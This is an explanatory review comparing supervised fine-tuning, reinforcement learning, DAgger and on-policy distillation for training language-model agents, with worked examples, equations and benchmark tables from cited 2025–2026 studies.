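$$p_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\sum_z m_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

RLPR, a method described in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025), gives a chain of reasoning more reward if it makes the reference answer more likely. This needs no separate judge, but the reference is only one possible wording, so a chain that leads to a different correct answer may get too little credit. The paper also describes SRL, which breaks an expert's solution into actions and rewards the model for choosing similar ones.

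Wang, Gao and Ke's own method is for material with written reasoning, such as proofs. It hides formulas or steps and rewards the model for filling them in, or shuffles the steps and rewards the model for restoring their order. The reward for reordering is the share of steps in the right position, so an answer that swaps two of five steps scores 0.6. This can be harsh, because an answer that moves the first step to the end scores 0 even though the other four steps are still in order.

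After this stage, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems with checkable answers. Across two small models and four benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy was on average 9.86% higher in relative terms than with GRPO alone, which would raise a score of 30% to about 33%. However, the first stage used equal numbers of proofs and calculation problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. It also doesn't show whether the models got better at writing proofs, because all four benchmarks had checkable answers.

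## The view that agents must learn by acting

An agent repairing software is also checked at the end, but before the tests run it has to choose which files to open, which commands to try and which lines to change. Those choices determine what it sees next, which is the main reason for thinking that RL suits interactive environments best. A demonstration of the DeepChem repair records only the output of the demonstrator's commands. A model that searches for a different word gets output that the demonstration doesn't contain. If it then edits the wrong file, it has to work in a broken repository that no demonstrator saw. This is how small errors compound in the classic bound on imitation. With RL, the model trains on the situations its own actions lead to.

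There are also many good ways to do the repair. One engineer searches for the function that reports the size, another writes a failing script and follows it through the code, and a third starts from the existing tests. As with the wording of a summary, the SFT loss penalizes a model for preferring an equally good alternative to the demonstration. A correct repair passes the final tests whichever route led to it, and no human has to judge it.

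Demonstrations can solve part of this problem. A developer could collect examples of many ways to reach the same fix and include mistakes followed by recoveries. But the developer would have to guess which mistakes this model will make, and the guesses would go out of date as the model improved.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a much broader version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL. They describe an "era of simulation", in which RL mastered Go, chess and video games but couldn't cope with open-ended problems, followed by an "era of human data", in which language models became general by learning from people's text. In their view, the second era gave up a valuable ability, that of an agent to discover knowledge for itself. They expect the next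 era to combine that ability with the generality of language models.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't exceed them across many important topics, and that the human data that could still improve a strong agent is running out. The data that replaces it has to get better as the agent does, so any fixed method of making synthetic data will soon become inadequate. Data from the agent's own experience does improve with the agent. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, and RL then generated a hundred million more through interaction with a proof checker.

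Silver and Sutton envision agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream, interact through sensors and ordinary computer interfaces as well as conversation, and perhaps reason in something other than human language. These agents would also learn from a different kind of reward. Silver and Sutton call an expert's rating of a cake recipe "human prejudgement" because the expert scores the recipe without seeing its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is "grounded" in the environment, even though it still comes from a person. For a vague goal such as "improve my fitness", they suggest a reward function that combines heart rate, sleep and steps, and changes when the user says the results are unsatisfactory.

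AlphaProof is a favorable case for this argument because a proof checker determines with certainty whether each attempt is correct. A user's heart rate is harder to learn from, since it depends on many things besides the agent's advice and may take months to change. *Echo* (2026) describes how agents already in use gather huge amounts of experience in people's digital workspaces but get no automatic signal of whether a change achieved what the user wanted. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore most convincing where something like a test suite already exists. Even there, current training uses only part of what they propose, because agents mostly learn from separate attempts that each start from a fresh copy of the environment.

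### One training episode

In the software-repair system of Golubev and colleagues, the trainer starts each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated machine containing the repository as it was before the repair. The model receives the bug report and instructions for its tools. It can run shell commands, search and open files, replace a range of lines, and submit its repair.

In the DeepChem task, the model might first reason that something is counting rows incorrectly and search the code for the function that reports the dataset's size. The sandbox runs the search and adds the matching lines to the model's context. The model reads one of the files, then writes a script that builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and prints the size. The script prints 10. The model's first edit doesn't fix the bug, but after the second the script prints 9, and the model submits. The trainer then runs the task's tests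 on the edited repository and gives a reward of 1 if they pass.

Very long attempts lose some of that reward. The penalty begins at a threshold of $L$ turns and grows steadily until the maximum, $T_{\max}$:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\frac{L-\text{turns}}{T_{\max}-L}$$

If the threshold were 30 turns and the maximum 40, a successful repair that took 35 turns would score 0.5.

The trainer makes ten attempts at each task and computes their advantages as GRPO does for mathematics. If three of the ten pass without a length penalty, each successful run gets +1.53 and each failed run gets −0.65. Leaving out the limits on how far one update can move a token's probability, the gradient estimate is

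$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sum_{t}m_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid \text{all earlier text})$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of run $i$. The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if the model wrote token $t$ and 0 if the token came from the sandbox, and $N$ is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. If a 20-token search command returns 600 tokens of matching code, only the command's 20 tokens count. Because the average is over tokens, not runs, a sixty-turn failure usually affects the update more than a fifteen-turn one.

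The 600 tokens stay in the context, since the model needs them to choose its next command. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, excludes such tokens both from the loss and from the ratio of new to old probabilities that corrects for slightly outdated samples. Otherwise, a successful run would teach the model to reproduce the database rows it had happened to read. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends building the mask piece by piece as the run proceeds and having the program stop if the mask and the text differ in length, because the mistake is easy to make and produces no obvious error. (SFT can do without the mask, and *Don't Mask the Environment* gives a reason to drop it there: predicting the output requires anticipating what a command will do.)

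Before RL, Golubev and colleagues ran the 72B model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and fine-tuned it once on the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. This raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, from 11.4% to 20.5%. More than 100 iterations of RL then raised it to 39.0%. These scores are far below those of 2026 agents, but RL produced a large gain without a stronger teacher model.

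Training without RL can also produce such a score. Golubev and colleagues list other software agents for comparison, including SWE-agent-LM, a 32B model that went from 14.3% to 40.2% by learning from a stronger model's demonstrations. DeepSWE, which used RL on a different 32B model, went from 23.0% to 42.2%. These systems had different starting models and tools, so we can't use the scores to rank the methods, but they do show that learning from a good enough teacher could bring a 2025 agent to about the same score as RL could.

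### RL and SFT on the same tool-use data

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, June 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The IBM researchers trained four models in tool use with a system called PROVE. They built 20 servers, with 343 tools between them, that imitate services such as a bank, a calendar, a shop and a file system. The servers keep track of what the agent does, so a transfer lowers the account balance and a later payment can fail for lack of funds. Each attempt gets its own copy of the servers' state.

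A 31B teacher model produced most of the training data by holding conversations on these servers. The researchers first looked up which accounts, products and people existed on each server, so that the requests would mention only those. They then replayed each conversation on a fresh server to check whether the tool calls still worked. The resulting dataset had about 13,500 examples, including some where the right action was to ask a question or call no tool. They trained one version of each model on these examples with SFT and another with RL on the live servers. Each cell in the table gives a model's scores before training, after SFT, and after RL.

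| Model | BFCL Multi-Turn (chains of function calls) | τ²-bench (customer service) | T-Eval (planning and other tool skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 / 26.2 / 29.0 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 28.6 | 76.7 / 74.7 / 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 22.4 / 26.9 | 25.8 / 11.5 / 29.3 | 78.8 / 76.3 / 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 / 22.5 / 16.8 | 15.0 / 15.2 / 21.8 | 66.9 / 72.2 / 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 / 29.0 / 33.5 | 24.9 / 19.6 / 31.3 | 73.5 / 75.2 / 77.9 |

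RL beat SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On the customer-service benchmark, SFT lowered the scores of three of the four models by 5.4, 14.3 and 5.3 points, while RL raised all four by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Abdelaziz and colleagues conclude that copying the synthetic conversations damaged the models' existing multi-turn behavior, and that the reward turned the data into reliable tool use.

The SFT baseline was not strong, though. It was three passes over the data with no reported tuning, whereas RL used a learning rate chosen for each model from three candidates. That choice mattered a lot, because at the highest rate RL also made Qwen2.5-7B and Granite much worse on multi-turn benchmarks. Qwen3-8B, which SFT damaged most, needed an RL learning rate one-twentieth of Qwen3-4B's to train stably. Perhaps it was easy to damage, and gentler SFT would have done less harm.

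Some of the smaller differences may not mean much either. When the researchers regenerated the data with another teacher, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score after RL fell from 29.0 to 22.6, below SFT's 26.2 with the original data. They describe the difference between the two teachers' results as within noise. If a change of 6.4 points is noise, so are RL's leads of 2.8 to 4.5 points on that benchmark. RL's leads on τ²-bench are larger, at 6.6 to 17.8 points, and are the best evidence in the study.

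The reward also depended little on the live servers. It gave credit for valid calls, for covering the steps in a reference solution, for choosing the reference's tools and for matching its argument values, and it subtracted points for too many calls. Of the 1.3 points a run could earn, only about 0.17 depended on whether the server executed the calls without error. An agent that reached the user's goal by a completely different route would have lost most of the reward. The study is therefore stronger evidence for training on live replies than for letting the environment judge success. The details of the reward also mattered. Without the credit for argument values, which carried the smallest weight, Qwen3-4B scored 24.5 on τ²-bench after RL, slightly below the untrained model.

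SFT did better than RL in the chemistry tool study, but its models were trained and tested on the same kind of question. The three benchmarks here differ from the training conversations, so some of RL's advantage may come from carrying over better to new tasks.

### How developers build agents in 2026

Developers rarely choose just one method. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), an October report on an open model with 320 billion parameters, describes two stages of SFT before any RL, the first on more than 240 billion tokens and the second on more than 50 billion. The loss covered the model's responses and tool calls but not the users' instructions or the tools' output. Together, the two stages used about 1% as many tokens as the 29 trillion in earlier training, but that is still very large for fine-tuning. Some of that earlier training already included agents' runs, from a collection of more than a million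 executable tasks.

RL then trained the model inside several harnesses. A harness is a program, such as Claude Code or Codex, that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and manages its context. Similar tools have different names and formats in different harnesses, and even in different versions of the same harness. During development, an earlier version of IQuest-Q1 made 35 tool-call errors in one long task because it had learned mostly from one format. GRPO compared only attempts that used the same harness and version, since otherwise an attempt might get a high advantage just for having easier tools.

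IQuest's developers also work out why an attempt failed before they train on it. If the model made a mistake, the failure counts. If the sandbox or the agent program broke for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior, they mask the failure so that it doesn't affect the update. If the verifier is faulty, they discard the sample. Without masking, if a package server went offline just as the DeepChem tests started, every command in the attempt would get a negative advantage, even if the repair was perfect.

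It is easy to exclude too many attempts from training. DeepSWE's developers recommended masking attempts that ran out of time, turns or context, but *SWE-Master* (2026) found that doing so made the reward fall steadily until training collapsed. A likely reason is that the model often reaches these limits because of its own behavior rather than a problem with the environment. In Golubev and colleagues' system, attempts often became too long because the agent was repeating itself, so discarding them removed the examples that would have discouraged looping.

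Larger laboratories follow a similar order. For its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). It then combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student makes its own attempts and the specialists score every token. This replaced the final round of RL on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for V3.2. IQuest-Q1 likewise ends with distillation from four specialists. Both pipelines use RL to produce the expert behavior and distillation to transfer it to the final model.

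These reports show what developers do without showing how much each stage contributes. *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) tested one part of the recipe on small models that answer questions by searching. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 12% accuracy with RL alone and over 20% when SFT came first. But the best result, 22.5%, came from Llama-3.2-3B with RL and no SFT. An SFT stage is a sensible default for a model that can't yet use its tools, and a developer can check whether it is needed by measuring how often the untrained model succeeds. (As for what RL adds, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, which bears on whether RL teaches new abilities.)

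### Conversation as an environment

A user is also an interactive environment, because the user's replies depend on what the model says. For example, a tenant might ask whether to sue over a deposit. The best advice depends on which state the tenant lives in, so a good adviser might ask that first. A judge who sees only the first response may prefer a long general answer to a short question. If the reward comes after the whole conversation, the question can get credit for the better advice it made possible. A fixed set of conversations can't fully provide this feedback, because the recorded users were replying to questions the model didn't ask.

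Real people are too slow and expensive for the many thousands of conversations that RL needs, so developers have another language model play the user. This practice began in benchmarks such as τ-bench, where a model acting as a customer talks to an agent that has tools and must follow company rules. In τ²-bench, the customer can also make changes in the environment. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that simulated users are now also used in training, in systems such as MUA-RL.

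Simulated users are easier for an agent to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and behaved more alike. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more generously than people did.

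*UserProxyBench* found that the most common failure of simulated users is almost undetectable from the agent's reward. In one example, the simulated customer gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, so the task no longer tests whether the agent would collect that information. The agent may still complete the task and earn the full reward. This could do more harm in training than in testing. An agent that never has to ask for a phone number gets no practice at asking, and if questions make the conversation longer, a penalty on length could even train it to stop asking.

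An agent's measured success also depends on which model plays the customer, and in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) this choice changed the same agent's success rate on τ-bench retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points. The researchers then ran the tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers had underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

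This also affects how to read the PROVE results, since one large Qwen model played the customer in every τ²-bench test. The agents trained with SFT and RL faced the same customer, so the comparison is fair, but RL's gains of 3.5 to 6.8 points might be larger or smaller with real people. Developers can still train against simulated users if they vary the models that play the users, stop those models from volunteering information, and test the finished agent on real users. Silver and Sutton would prefer agents to learn from real users, but those users would have to put up with the agent's early mistakes.

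### What environments cost

The verifier for the divisibility question is a few lines of code that work for thousands of similar questions. An agent task needs much more. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates ordinary software through the screen, lists three requirements: a user goal, a prepared workspace and a way to check the outcome. Even with all three, the agent may rarely succeed at the hardest tasks, which leaves RL with little to reinforce.

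Many candidate tasks are unusable. Golubev and colleagues began with 21,336 software bugs that already had tests and working environments, and kept about a third. They dropped tasks with unclear descriptions, tasks whose tests required the agent to guess particular names, and very large changes. They also ran the tests 50 times to find those that gave inconsistent results on the same code. IQuest's developers keep a task only if its reference solution passes the tests and a solution that does nothing fails them.

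RL also requires running the environments many times. In the first stage of Golubev and colleagues' RL, each iteration covered 300 tasks with ten attempts at each, or 3,000 complete runs. The second stage used 100 tasks per iteration. Training took more than 100 iterations, which adds up to at least 100,000 runs. A developer also needs working environments to collect demonstrations for SFT, but can reuse those demonstrations, while RL needs new runs every time the model changes.

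In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the infrastructure that learning by acting requires at a large laboratory. One unit of DeepSeek's sandbox platform has about 160 machines, with 30,000 processor cores and about 250 terabytes of memory. It runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 at once, and a single job can request up to 32,000. In the most common category, half of the sandboxes last longer than 17 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours.

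The processors are idle for most of this time because the sandboxes are waiting for the model to write its next command. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processing capacity they request. DeepSeek can therefore fit 3,200 lightweight sandboxes on one machine, but each must keep its files and running programs in place while it waits. Storage is harder to share because almost every task needs its own repository and its own versions of other software. In one week, the files for these environments came to more than 130 terabytes, and a typical set of files served only one to three sandboxes within a job.

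Long runs also make interruptions harder to handle. DeepSeek's scheduler can stop a job at any time to free its graphics processors for more urgent work. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that restarting unfinished attempts from the beginning would bias the training. Short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so they would be overrepresented, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last one saved, while the platform preserves the sandbox.

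Developers can make several tasks from one working environment. IQuest's developers rewrite the instructions, insert new faults into working code or make an easy task harder, and then check the altered version again. This lets them reuse a repository's setup across tasks, although every attempt at a task still needs its own sandbox.

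## The view that a teacher should correct the learner's own attempts

The choice between SFT and RL combines two separate choices: whose situations the model trains on, and how much feedback it gets in each. SFT gives a target for every token, but in situations the teacher reached. RL uses situations the model reached itself, but usually gives one score per attempt. A trainer can instead have a teacher correct every step of the model's own attempts.

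*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach, where the beginner finds out who won but not which moves mattered. SFT on a teacher's examples is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves.

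### One objective, several methods

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write all these methods as one objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a(\cdot\mid s)}\big[w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a situation, meaning everything in the model's context before it acts. The label $a$ is an action for that situation, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly training raises or lowers the label's probability. Each update treats $s$, $a$ and $w$ as fixed data, and the methods differ in where these come from. We write $\pi_e$ for the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ for the student.

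| Method | Situations | Labels | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher's runs | Teacher's actions | 1 |
| RL | Student's runs | Student's actions | Advantage |
| On-policy distillation | Student's runs | Student's actions | $\log\pi_e(a\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ |
| DAgger | Runs in which both take turns | Teacher's actions | 1 |
| AggreVaTe | Runs that the student starts and the teacher finishes | Teacher's actions | 1 |

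DAgger and SFT differ only in the situations they train on, and on-policy distillation and RL differ only in their weights, so comparing the two methods in either pair can isolate the effect of one choice. A gap between DAgger and on-policy distillation is harder to interpret because they differ in all three respects.

### DAgger turn by turn

Before each round of DAgger, the trainer chooses a probability $\beta$ that the teacher will act on any given turn. With $\beta=0.6$, a run on the DeepChem repair would go like this:

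1. The teacher reads the history so far and writes the command it would run. The trainer saves this command as the label for the turn.
2. With probability 0.6, the sandbox runs the teacher's command. Otherwise the student writes its own command, and the sandbox runs that.
3. The output joins the history, and the process repeats until the agent submits a repair or runs out of turns.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's label for every turn, including the turns on which the student acted.
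5. The trainer lowers $\beta$ and collects new runs with the updated student.

Suppose the student opens the wrong file at turn 4. The teacher labels that turn with the search it would have run instead. At turn 5 the history contains the wrong file, and the teacher's label is a step that recovers from the mistake. Runs by the teacher alone would rarely include such a recovery.

Ross and colleagues' original algorithm pools the labels from every round, whereas Li and colleagues train on each new batch. They also test a version based on AggreVaTe, a later relative of DAgger, in which the student acts alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher takes over.

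### A score for every token

In on-policy distillation the student makes the whole attempt, and the teacher then scores each token $y_t$:

$$A_t=\log\pi_e(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A token scores −2.3 if the student gave it a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, and +1.1 if the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9. These scores replace the advantages in an ordinary policy gradient. Their average over the student's tokens is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. SFT and DAgger instead reduce the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's tokens.

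In the divisibility question, a student might correctly subtract 499 and 199 from 999 to get 301, then write "So the answer is 301" without adding back the 99 multiples of 10. A good teacher would give "So" a low probability because more work remains. It would hardly penalize the final "301", which is the obvious way to finish the sentence. Thinking Machines observed this pattern on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as arithmetic, ignoring the melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

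The teacher only has to read the learner's attempt, which is much faster than writing one, and it can score an unfinished attempt. Thinking Machines' version credits each token with only its own score. An exact calculation would also count the later disagreements between teacher and learner that the token leads to, but including them didn't improve results.

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often withhold, while DAgger needs only the teacher's text. DAgger can also show the student a command it would almost never write, whereas on-policy distillation mostly adjusts what the student already does. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the sampled token made the gradient noisy and training often unstable. Even with this full comparison,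 reverse KL gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability.

### A comparison on software repair

Li and colleagues trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They ran DAgger for five rounds of 512 tasks, drawn from a pool of 2,338. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on 100 held-out tasks from the same collection and on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

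| Training | 4B, held-out | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, DAgger scored 3.9 points higher than on-policy distillation at 4B parameters and 3.6 points higher at 8B, or about 18 and 17 more tasks solved. Either gap alone could be partly due to chance, but it is encouraging that DAgger did better at both sizes.

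DAgger's lead over SFT, 4.4 and 6.4 points, is better evidence that it helps to train on situations the student reaches, since both methods copy the teacher's actions. But the methods also filtered their data differently. SFT kept only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while DAgger kept any run that ended in a valid submission. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the 4B student trained with SFT peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19% as it got more training samples, while the one trained with DAgger reached 26%.

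The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the other three. Even at 60%, the student had only a 6.4% chance of taking any particular three turns in a row, whereas a deployed student takes every turn. The result therefore supports training on the student's mistakes while a teacher takes most of the turns, but it doesn't show that fully on-policy runs are best.

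GRPO did surprisingly badly, but the comparison was uneven. GRPO had no teacher and trained on 293 tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the DAgger students had the pool of 2,338. RL can work for software repair, since Golubev and colleagues' much larger RL run nearly doubled a 72B model's score on the same benchmark. The table does show how much a teacher helps a weak student. The untrained 4B model submitted a patch in only 52% of its runs. GRPO raised this to 53%, while every method with a teacher raised it to at least 97%.

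### Corrections partway through, and how far agents drift

When DAgger is used for software repair and the student's command runs instead of the teacher's, nobody finds out whether the teacher's advice would have worked. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the student begin and hand over to an expert model at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert finishes the run, and tests check the result. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert took over and fixed it. Training uses only the expert's part of runs that pass the tests.

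They also measured the drift that motivates all these methods. They took 7B and 32B students that had already learned from the runs of an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had each model attempt ten problems, producing 50 runs per model. Another model turned the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. For each turn they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the students' histories and another to the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance $d$ between them:

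$$d^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term compares the average histories ($\mu$), and the second compares how the histories vary around those averages ($\Sigma$). The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising steadily after that. The distance between two sets of the expert's own runs stayed very small.

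So copying the expert had not kept the students in the expert's situations. The distances are rough, because each distribution came from only ten histories. A student could also be far from the expert without being wrong, if it repaired the code by a different but equally good route. Li and colleagues measured something closer to error, the disagreement between the 4B student and its teacher in situations the student reached. With SFT, this disagreement, measured as reverse KL, fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

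The corrections helped Lauffer and colleagues' 32B student. It began at 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified and reached 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs. When it was trained instead on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones, it reached 39.0% with fewer examples. With 2,000 complete runs alongside the corrected ones, it reached 40.0%.

These gains depended on careful filtering. When the model was also trained to copy the student's part of each corrected run, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, hardly better than with no training. Keeping runs in which an agent repeated itself lowered the score to 36.4%, even though these runs made up under 4% of the examples and had all passed the tests. Fine-tuning on runs that the student completed successfully by itself made the 32B model much worse.

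### What on-policy distillation saves

Thinking Machines reproduces a comparison from Alibaba's Qwen3 report of the compute used by reinforcement learning and by training in which a teacher corrects the learner's own attempts. Both methods started from a small model that had already learned from a teacher's examples.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
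| RL | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought an 8B model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The trend suggests that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, SFT would have taken 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the teacher's examples already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them.

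None of these figures includes the compute used to create the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8B model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same AIME score in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines explains that most of the compute in RL goes to searching for a good strategy, and that a student can learn the final strategy without repeating the search, although the search must still be done once to produce the teacher.

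An older version of a model can also be the teacher. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with ordinary chat, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept the new knowledge.

### When the student's attempts mislead the teacher

A teacher's corrections may be poor when the student's attempt is unlike anything the teacher would write. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* by sampling the student's attempts once, before training, and reusing them throughout with the same scoring formula. Training on these fixed attempts gave better results than training on fresh ones in 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs, all training on mathematics.

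The result depended on how similar the student and teacher were at the start, measured by how many of their 64 most likely next tokens they shared. With a 62.5% overlap, a 1.7B student averaged 26.2% on four competition tests after ordinary on-policy distillation and 39.8% with fixed attempts. With an 89.3% overlap, another student scored 74.1% either way. When the models differed a lot, the student's fresh attempts tended to grow longer during training and fall into repeated self-correction, which made them even less like what the teacher would write.

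On the two pairs where Zhao and colleagues also tried fixed attempts written by the teacher, the student's own attempts did better, which is evidence against plain copying. Students seem to benefit from working on their own kind of mistakes, but the attempts don't always have to be fresh. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that forward KL worked well whichever model wrote the attempts, while reverse KL did better with the student's. DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation in software repair may therefore come partly from its loss function.

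In long agent tasks, an attempt has more time to go wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher gave the student's actions lower probability with each turn. They take this to mean that the teacher's advice becomes less reliable, although a good teacher should also give bad actions low probability. The success of their remedy is better evidence for their interpretation. The teacher took every turn at the start of training, then gradually fewer, and none after 80% of the steps. In simulated household, science and shopping tasks, this raised success rates by an average of 25.5% in relative terms over ordinary on-policy distillation.

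### The model as its own teacher

A model can teach itself if one copy has information that the other lacks. *VASPO* (2026) describes the general form of this method. The student copy attempts a response given only the prompt. The teacher, an identical copy, is then given that attempt along with privileged information, such as a solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities.

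Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback from the environment as the extra information. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by zero. The model reads the error message and recalculates the probability of every token in its original program. Tokens that look worse in light of the error get negative scores, and the rest barely change. With $f$ for the feedback, the score is

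$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

This method can learn from each of eight attempts that all crashed, whereas GRPO would learn nothing from them. On programming problems, an 8B model trained with it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Where the environment returned only a score, the researchers showed the model one of its own successful attempts instead. After five hours of training on science questions and tool use, this version beat GRPO in seven of ten comparisons.

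Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put a demonstration in the teacher copy's context. This turns ordinary SFT examples into feedback on the student's own attempts, and it taught new tasks better than SFT did. Self-distillation still relies on the model using the extra information well. Hübotter and colleagues found that its advantage grew with model size, which fits this, because larger models learn better from their context. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that self-distillation worked well for specializing a model in one task but was fragile when a model had to learn several in succession.

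### Large laboratories and the missing teacher

Several large developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one, as DeepSeek did for V4. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model that learned from teachers trained separately on areas such as mathematics, coding and search. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, just below the best teacher's 74.2%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above the teacher's 93.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it gained 2.9 points but remained 6.3 points behind the teacher. By default, MiMo's training adds an ordinary outcome reward to the scores the teachers give the model's attempts.

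NVIDIA added a similar stage to its pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) to avoid relying only on successive RL stages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using it for Super but not for Lightning, and warns that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) combines one expert in reasoning and agent tasks with another in helpfulness and safety.

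The Solar report argues that SFT on the specialists' outputs would leave the student without guidance after its own mistakes. This may matter less in practice than the report suggests. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data matched the on-policy method, and merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains.

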